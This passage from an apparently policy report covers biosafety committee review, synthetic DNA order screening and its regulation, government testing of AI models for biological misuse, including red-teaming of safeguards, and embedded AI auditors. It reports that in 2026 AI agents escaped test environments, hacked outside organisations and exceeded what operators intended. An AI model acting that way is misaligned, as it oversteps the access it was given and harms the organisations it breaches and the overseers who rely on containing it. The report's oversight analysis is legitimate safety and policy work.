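To make room for the extra work, the proposed changes would let one committee member or a small group approve lower-risk projects, which is not allowed now (NIH 2026). The full committee would still review work with the most dangerous pathogens, and NIH would also have to approve some projects, such as research on a new animal virus that has no official containment recommendation. Approvals would last at most three years.

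ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's association, had asked for tiers of this kind in March. They seem sensible, because a committee that spends less time on routine cell cultures has more time for work on bird flu. The risk is that someone misclassifies a project and only one person reads it. The full committee would learn of each such approval only after it was granted.

Under the draft policy, institutions would have to post incident reports on their websites, with permitted redactions, even for many minor incidents that they need not report to NIH. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH could not use those reports to punish them unless an infection or a release into the environment had occurred. The public reports would make institutions more accountable, while the confidential ones are more likely to include embarrassing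 details that others can learn from. NIH (2026) has also drafted a compulsory template for committee minutes, which should make institutions easier to compare.

### Research without federal money

Nearly all of this review depends on federal funding. If a private company that had never taken federal money proposed the same bird flu study, no NIH official or central body would have to see it. The select agent rules would still apply if the virus was a highly pathogenic strain.

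A few local governments have extended the NIH rules to research they would not otherwise cover. Since 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required laboratories that work with recombinant DNA to follow the rules, whoever funds the research. The city has since become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so local review evidently did not drive the industry away.

It can also be unclear whether a university must consult federal officials before starting an experiment. In October 2022 Boston University scientists reported that they had combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. Only the university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had reviewed the work, and both had approved it. Federal officials learned of the project when it became public. NIH officials complained that the university had not consulted them, and the university answered that it did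 not have to because it had paid for the experiments itself.

The July 2026 policy would partly prevent a repeat. A university that receives federal life sciences money must now assess all its research in this field, including projects funded by other means, and report potentially dangerous ones to its main funding agency. But it has to report only once a year, so an experiment could be over before the agency learns of it. The ban itself still covers only federally funded research, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that ending all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation.

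Companies can reasonably object that mandatory review might expose trade secrets, and that most of them do nothing that could cause a pandemic. A law could meet both concerns by applying only to the small class of experiments that the federal policy already covers, and by letting reviewers examine the documents in confidence. British regulators already review private projects involving genetic modification, as the previous section described.

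### Researchers' objections

Researchers' most concrete complaint is about delay. The central body's 90 days begin only when it has all the documents, and the target applies "to the extent practicable". If the reviewers are late, the project is not approved automatically. For the virologist, central review could lengthen the wait for a grant to about a year. Supporters can reply that three months is a modest delay for an experiment that might start a pandemic, and that agencies can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency. That is reasonable if the body keeps to its timetable, but scientists whose projects have been suspended since 2025 have little reason to expect that it will.

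Another objection is that scientists will avoid whole subjects to stay out of trouble. 虎嗅网 reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. It also reports that officials halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), infectious disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

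The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics of gain-of-function research also argue that scientists could learn as much from safer methods, such as computer modelling. Neither side can show how many useful projects scientists have abandoned, because there is no record of proposals that were never written.

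The penalties discourage research further, because scientists can incur them by failing to recognise and report research that unexpectedly proves dangerous. Cautious scientists will therefore flag harmless projects, which could overload the central body, while others will avoid labelling their work dangerous because the label brings months of delay. A lighter penalty for honest mistakes would make reports more accurate.

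Vague definitions are the most serious problem. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, which were easy to apply but missed anything new. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change to a system based on the possible consequences of research. This system can cover a virus nobody has seen before, but scientists can no longer check a list to find out whether an experiment is covered. Critics of formal risk assessment argue that reviewers have too little data on accidents to weigh risks against benefits. Others answer that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

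Examples would help more than another attempt at a perfect definition. The central body could publish short accounts of projects it accepted, changed or rejected, with sensitive details removed, so that scientists and committees could compare their own proposals with earlier decisions. Building up such a record takes years of steady practice, but the government issued or replaced its main review policy in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute warns in Issues in Science and Technology that reviewers cannot develop expertise if the rules change with each administration.

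## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order may be able to stop a dangerous project that no official has heard of. Inspectors and reviewers mostly deal with people who have registered a laboratory or applied for a grant, but these companies also deal with people who have done neither. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. In 2002 scientists showed that poliovirus could be assembled from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s private developers had written software that suppliers could use voluntarily to check orders, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

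Suppliers' own employees still do nearly all the screening of synthetic DNA orders. No national law in the United States or Britain requires this screening, and neither country has inspectors who visit suppliers to see how well they do it.

### From order to delivery

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from the Ebola virus because it is developing a diagnostic test. A careful supplier would handle the order in four steps:

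1. Software compares the sequence with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether a person in that position would plausibly need the material.
3. A trained employee examines doubtful cases. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, so a match often means nothing. The Ebola match is real, so the employee might ask about the project or call the university's biosafety officer.
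4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, and reports it to the authorities if suspicions remain. It keeps a record either way, which investigators may need years later.

Under a ban on selling dangerous sequences, suppliers would still have to do most of the screening work, because they would need to recognise the sequences. The ban would also cut off laboratories that need these sequences for vaccines and tests.

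Several outside organisations shape the procedure without checking that suppliers follow it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a trade group, has a protocol for its members to screen orders and customers, as Legis1 describes. It has no authority over companies that do not join. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, offers free screening software and works on common standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a standard for makers of synthetic genes that covers screening. In the United States, NIST develops ways to measure how well screening works.

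### How many screeners a supplier needs

The number of people a supplier needs depends mainly on how often its software raises an alarm:

screeners = orders per day × share flagged × hours per flag ÷ hours each person works per day

If a large supplier receives 10,000 orders a day, its software flags 1% of them, and each flag takes half an hour to resolve, review takes 50 hours a day. That requires about seven full-time screeners working seven hours each, or eight to nine on the payroll to cover holidays and sickness. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the workload changes with the share of orders flagged.

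| Share of orders flagged | Flags per day | Hours of review | Full-time screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 35.7 |

Almost all of these flags would be false alarms. If one order in a million came from someone with bad intentions, this supplier would receive one every 100 days, among about 10,000 flags. Each of the seven screeners would see a real case roughly once in three years, which is so rare that it would be hard to stay alert for one.

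A supplier can spend less on staff to review flagged orders by making its screening software less sensitive, but the software may then miss dangerous orders more often. The supplier pays for the review of every false alarm, but most of the harm from a missed order would fall on the public. Better software can reduce false alarms without missing dangerous orders more often, but a customer or regulator who sees only that the number of flags has fallen can't tell whether the software has improved or become less sensitive.

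Rules on sequence length also affect the workload. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 US framework had suppliers check sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), with a stricter requirement due in October 2026. Its replacement applies to orders of 50 nucleotides or more. Shorter sequences are harder to match to one organism, so false alarms will probably rise unless the software improves.

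### The rules in December 2026

Governments can publish voluntary screening guidance, attach screening conditions to research funding, or make screening compulsory. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three options. Britain currently relies on guidance and the United States on funding conditions, while the European Commission has proposed compulsory screening.

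| Rules | Status | Who checks suppliers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced on November 5, 2026 | No one routinely; suppliers vouched for themselves | Loss of federally funded customers |
| US national policy of November 2026 | Phased in until October 2027 | NIST tests them; the health department lists those that qualify | Unlisted suppliers lose federally funded customers; buyers who break the rules can lose funding |
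| British guidance | Voluntary | No one | None |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | National authorities | Penalties set by each member state |
| US Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Bill in committee | Commerce Department, with help from NIST | Loss of certified status; damages of up to $750,000 |

The 2024 framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. Researchers could check this by looking for a statement on the supplier's website, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). In one such statement, *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies attests in a single paragraph that it complies and promises to update the page if anything changes. The company may well have screened every order properly, but a careless one could have posted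 the same paragraph.

Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement DNA screening policy, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department.

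The most serious penalties fall on buyers. Researchers who buy from an unapproved supplier can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. False statements can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties should make universities careful about where they buy, but don't affect suppliers that have no federally funded customers.

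The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*.

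In the United States, the 2024 framework is no longer in place and the new buying rules have not yet fully taken effect. The health department's voluntary guidance still recommends that suppliers verify customers who order sequences of concern and keep records of the transfers, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains.

*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from the British science department (DSIT), makes much the same voluntary recommendations to public and private laboratories. British ministers are considering a law to require screening, possibly by amending existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The government has also commissioned a DSIT and RAND Europe survey that asks suppliers about implementing and monitoring screening. The answers could help it decide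 who would enforce a law, since the current guidance gives nobody that job.

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require suppliers throughout the EU to screen orders, whoever paid for them, which gives it a wider reach than the American policy. National authorities would enforce it, so suppliers might face a well-staffed authority in one country and a single part-time official in another.

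#### The American bill

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to anyone in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

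The bill would have the department audit suppliers' decisions about orders and customers, and test the suppliers at random intervals with simulated threats. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before it could lose its certified status. The Attorney General could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The department would also help suppliers with ambiguous orders, which could be particularly useful to a small firm with no virologist on staff.

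In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome other sections of the act, which concern testing new biosecurity tools and merging federal oversight.

A related House bill has been in committee since August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. California has considered its own bill, but suppliers and customers can easily do business across state lines.

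### Testing whether screening works

The main public function missing from DNA screening has been conformity testing, in which someone independent checks whether a company does what a standard requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory rules, reports that recent tests found gaps at several American companies. These tests are too few to show how common such gaps are, which is a reason to test suppliers regularly.

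A good test has to cover the staff as well as the software. NIST can measure a program by giving it a large set of sequences and counting its errors. Finding out whether an employee cleared a flag because the customer was in a hurry requires a realistic test order. Auditors can also reread a sample of the cases that screeners approved. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation called for both audits and stress tests, arguing that self-attestation cannot capture how a supplier performs under pressure.

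Sending more test orders makes weak screening easier to detect. A supplier that misses one dangerous order in ten has a 35% chance of catching all of ten test orders, but only a 4% chance of catching all of thirty. Sending thirty a year to each of fifty suppliers would take 1,500 orders, which a small team could probably manage. The tests would also give screeners who know about them a reason to take each flag seriously.

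Publishing test results is riskier for DNA screening than in most fields, because a public ranking of suppliers could direct malicious customers to those with the weakest screening. By contrast, inspectors can name a laboratory with poor records without helping anyone steal from it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily identify the weak suppliers. They also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. A testing body could publish totals for the whole industry and give each company's results only to the company and its regulator. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to act on the results, so another public auditor should be able to see the full file.

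Money is the more immediate problem. NIST's duties under the new policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that the government has not provided enough for the work. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in very little time. The Senate bill would give NIST more duties without authorising any money for them. If NIST can afford to verify software but not to test suppliers, the United States could end up with certified software in every company but little knowledge of how well people use it.

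### Cost and competition

Companies that screen orders have to charge for it, so competitors that don't screen can undercut them. NTI notes that the White House acknowledges this in the preamble to its policy. The IGSC and leading firms have long asked for rules that apply to everyone, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials made a similar request in a June 2026 letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

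Human review is a modest cost for a large supplier. If a screener costs $60 an hour, the 50 hours in the example come to $3,000 a day, or 30 cents an order. At a 5% flag rate, the cost would be $1.50 an order. A small company with 100 orders a day would have only one flag to resolve, but it would still need software, records, a trained employee and a backup, so its cost per order could easily be several times higher.

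This is why some people suspect large companies of wanting regulation to keep out small ones. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform standards would do the opposite, and that free software has already made compliance much cheaper. They are probably right about software, but companies still have to pay for staff. Small companies could share that expense by hiring an outside screening firm. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends expanding this industry, and the new US policy allows suppliers to use such firms.

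Franz and colleagues also cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. The result supports mandatory rules, but the exact ratio is unreliable because it must depend on an estimate of how many attacks or accidents screening would prevent, and there is very little data for making that estimate.

University researchers worry more about delay and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who supports the policy, expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers and considers some of its key terms vague. The Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster review to universities with a good record and exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks. The exemption looks sensible, but faster review for trusted institutions carries more risk because the threat can come from an insider, as in the 2001 anthrax case.

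Hopkins expects American market-access requirements to encourage screening abroad, because foreign companies will want to keep their American customers. But this incentive doesn't apply to their orders from customers in other countries. The Senate bill has a similar gap, since it covers sales to people in the United States but not American companies' exports. NTI wants Congress to cover both.

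## Government bodies that test AI models

Before ordering from a DNA supplier, a customer may spend months asking an AI model how to plan the work or why an experiment keeps failing. Three public bodies now try to find out how much this help would benefit someone with bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States work mostly by agreement with developers, but the EU AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate since August 2, 2026.

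### Testing a model for biological misuse

When a company lets a government body test a new model before release, the two sides first agree on access, and the terms largely determine what the testers can find. If the testers receive the version meant for the public, they will mostly learn how often it refuses dangerous requests. To learn what the model can do, they need a version that doesn't refuse. The two sides also have to agree on how long the tests last, how the testers protect the company's secrets and who may publish the results.

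The testers then choose which threats to examine. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Biosecurity is too broad to test directly, so testers break it into narrower questions, such as whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work or tell an expert why an experiment failed.

Automated question sets usually come first because they are quick and cheap to run. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Virologists with internet access got 22% right on average when answering questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model got 44%, which would look like a failure without the human score for comparison. Testers also give the same questions to earlier models to see whether a new one adds anything to the help people can already get.

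An AI model that answers questions well may still be little use to someone at a laboratory bench, and finding out takes a trial with people. Hong and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, 77 who could use AI models and the internet and 76 who could use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for part of the work of making a virus.

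Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, and five in the internet group did. Testers express such a result as uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.8

An uplift of 1 would mean that the models made no difference, so on this measure the AI group did slightly worse. But so few people finished in either group that chance could easily explain the gap. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

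The trial is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but companies have replaced those several times since. AISI was already more worried in December 2025, when it reported that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. Both findings could be right, since results depend heavily on the task and on how researchers define success. By the time a trial produces results, few people still use the model it tested. Question sets are quicker, but they measure something different. Governments probably need both, with an occasional trial to show what the question-set scores mean in practice.

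Testers also attack the model's safeguards by trying to make the public version answer requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for the second. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

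After testing, the testers report to the company, which can then make repairs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", Computer Weekly reported. Ministers also hear about the results, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can write directly to the prime minister. Its four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026) appeared on the government's website on November 30.

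Testing can itself cause accidents. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that in the summer of 2026 AISI was among the organisations whose AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Government testers therefore need to contain the models they work on, much as a laboratory contains a virus.

### Britain's institute

AISI has no power to compel companies, but they act on its findings. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The comparison is imperfect because companies write these documents themselves and some American findings may be secret.

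The institute also has some influence inside the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Narayan's September update to Parliament included AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks a model can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

The British government once promised to put the institute on a "statutory footing" and to set binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By July 2025 the government was more cautious. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*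 shows that a minister gave Parliament much the same answer in May 2026. Point-of-use rules work reasonably well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine, but they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment. The committee's MPs praise AISI's work but point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reported a similar complaint in July from researchers who want a dedicated regulator that can compel access and set conditions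 for release.

The government had shown some interest in legislating before the MPs published their report. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. A month earlier the government had declined to support an MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

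### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to document it. If a model could pose "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, including by attacking it, and to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations.

| Article | Power | Known use by late November 2026 |
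|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to many providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if necessary | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the safety duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It can also demand a model's source code for an evaluation, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as one of the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over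 frontier AI. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

Officials prefer to talk with a provider before using these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff and a provider discuss the provider's safety practices, as the "first tool of choice". The office has also set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

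The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as harder to answer than that title suggests. Mätzler's law firm, which represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and gives a slightly later date. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Companies therefore have a reason to cooperate early.

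#### The first dispute

The first serious test of the law concerns two accidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered them inadequate and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

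In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers have urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

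It is unclear whether the Commission can do so over these accidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the accidents. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and hacking a company does affect the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escaped agent well. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model involved was already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the strongest AI law in the world does not cover some of the most alarming accidents of 2026.

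### American decisions without the testers

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the model only days earlier, Transformer reports, but its findings apparently had little effect. The decision came out of a struggle for influence among the former AI adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable on June 30, and the model returned the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

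Outsiders could not work out what had triggered the ban. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a hacking model that rivals Mythos, on June 22 and met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). There may have been good reasons to treat the two companies differently, but nobody published any.

The administration then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but OpenAI complied and initially gave access only to organisations the government had approved. CAISI had a larger role this time. In July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that CAISI ran the tests and that OpenAI sent technical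 experts to Washington to answer questions.

Transformer still describes CAISI's part in the GPT-5.6 decision as peripheral. The two accounts are compatible, because CAISI examined the model but others decided what to do with it. The government had no agreed standard for release, so outsiders can't tell whether a worse test result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted for longer.

CAISI's work has become harder to judge since June, when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That month the White House finished a framework for testing models, but it is voluntary and concerns hacking (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI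 models remains hidden*. A framework about hacking also offers no guidance on what should happen if testers find that a model gives beginners substantial help with biology.

### The law in the United States

No federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing. In September 2026 the Senate blocked an attempt to make federal review compulsory. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that month that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

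A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing duties into law. It would not oblige companies to accept CAISI's advice, but it would make it harder for a future administration to abolish or ignore the centre. The more ambitious draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier companies to have one. Transformer reports that it stalled because it would also override state laws to an extent that most Democrats would not accept.

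States have gone further than Congress, though mostly by requiring disclosure:

| Law | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
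| Federal Trade Commission Act | Do not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission; mostly orders, with fines for breaking them |

Both state laws concentrate on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The computation threshold will cover less over time if companies keep learning to train better models with less computation. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. But the office has no duty to test the models and no obvious way to tell whether a summary is accurate.

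New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers and publish yearly reports. The placement makes some sense because financial regulators are used to reading companies' private documents and asking hard questions about them. Whether the office amounts to staffed oversight will depend on whom it hires.

The Federal Trade Commission has begun using a law that long predates AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving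 its customers, so the commission can enforce some promises that began as voluntary pledges. SB 53 should help by making companies put more of their promises in writing. The commission would find it much harder to pursue a company this way if the company had promised nothing and its model endangered people who aren't its customers.

### Agreement or compulsion

Voluntary access can come earlier and go deeper than the access the EU has so far obtained by law. AISI examined Mythos and Fable early enough for Anthropic to include AISI's findings in the models' safety document. The European Commission spent months asking for access to Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Companies may also give a trusted tester information, such as unfinished results or an engineer's private doubts about a safeguard, that they would give a regulator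 only after legal review.

An agreement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In the spring, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic had not yet done so (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*), and the Commission could do nothing about it. A company can also shorten the test period when a competitor is about to release a model, or withhold a model that worries its own staff. Developers who expect their models to test badly have the least reason to take part.

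A developer's home government can also obstruct foreign testers. AISI began testing the latest generation of models in October "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office, which suggests that British access depends partly on the US. A ban on foreign users like the one in June could shut out British testers even if the company wanted to give them access.

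A legal power to compel access still applies if a company changes its mind, and it may work before anyone uses it. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that the powers taking effect in August would secure access if necessary. Anthropic agreed in June to provide access. The approaching deadline probably helped, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

Legal powers are less useful without staff to exercise them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Powers are also hard to enforce abroad. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so Britain could pass a law that threatened their sales in Britain but would struggle to get an inspector into a data centre in Texas. A company might respond to such a law by releasing its model later in Britain.

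Opponents of a British law can also argue that it would damage the relationships AISI depends on. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. European experience suggests the danger is smaller than it looks. Most of the relevant providers signed the EU's code of practice, and the AI Office expected its informal dialogues to continue or intensify after August. But August was only a few months ago, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone.

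A government that has a good voluntary tester should probably keep the agreements and back them with a law. The law would give testers a right to examine powerful models before release, and also models that a company uses only internally. Point-of-use regulation does not cover internal models, and the EU Act may not either. Most companies would continue to cooperate, and the right would matter mainly when one refused. The law should also state which results would delay a release and who makes that decision. The Commerce Department had the power to stop Mythos and a team able to test it, but the people who used that power were not required to consult the team.

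## Independent auditors inside AI companies

Government testers mostly examine models shortly before release, but the most alarming AI accidents of summer 2026 happened earlier, while companies were still testing models internally. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work on their premises. These embedded evaluators can use some of a company's internal systems and talk to its staff, so they can investigate questions that testing a model doesn't answer, such as whether anyone was watching when it misbehaved. They have no legal powers, and an agreement with the company determines what they may see and publish.

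### Auditing a company, not just a model

METR (2026) had the usual access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could use the model remotely, read its unedited reasoning and try a version without guardrails, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before publishing its findings on September 1. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, another questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

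Such tests reveal little about how easily someone could steal a model, or what managers do when an engineer raises a concern. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims on such matters too, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses the AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack.
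- **Unintended behaviour:** the AI makes harmful mistakes or pursues the wrong goal.
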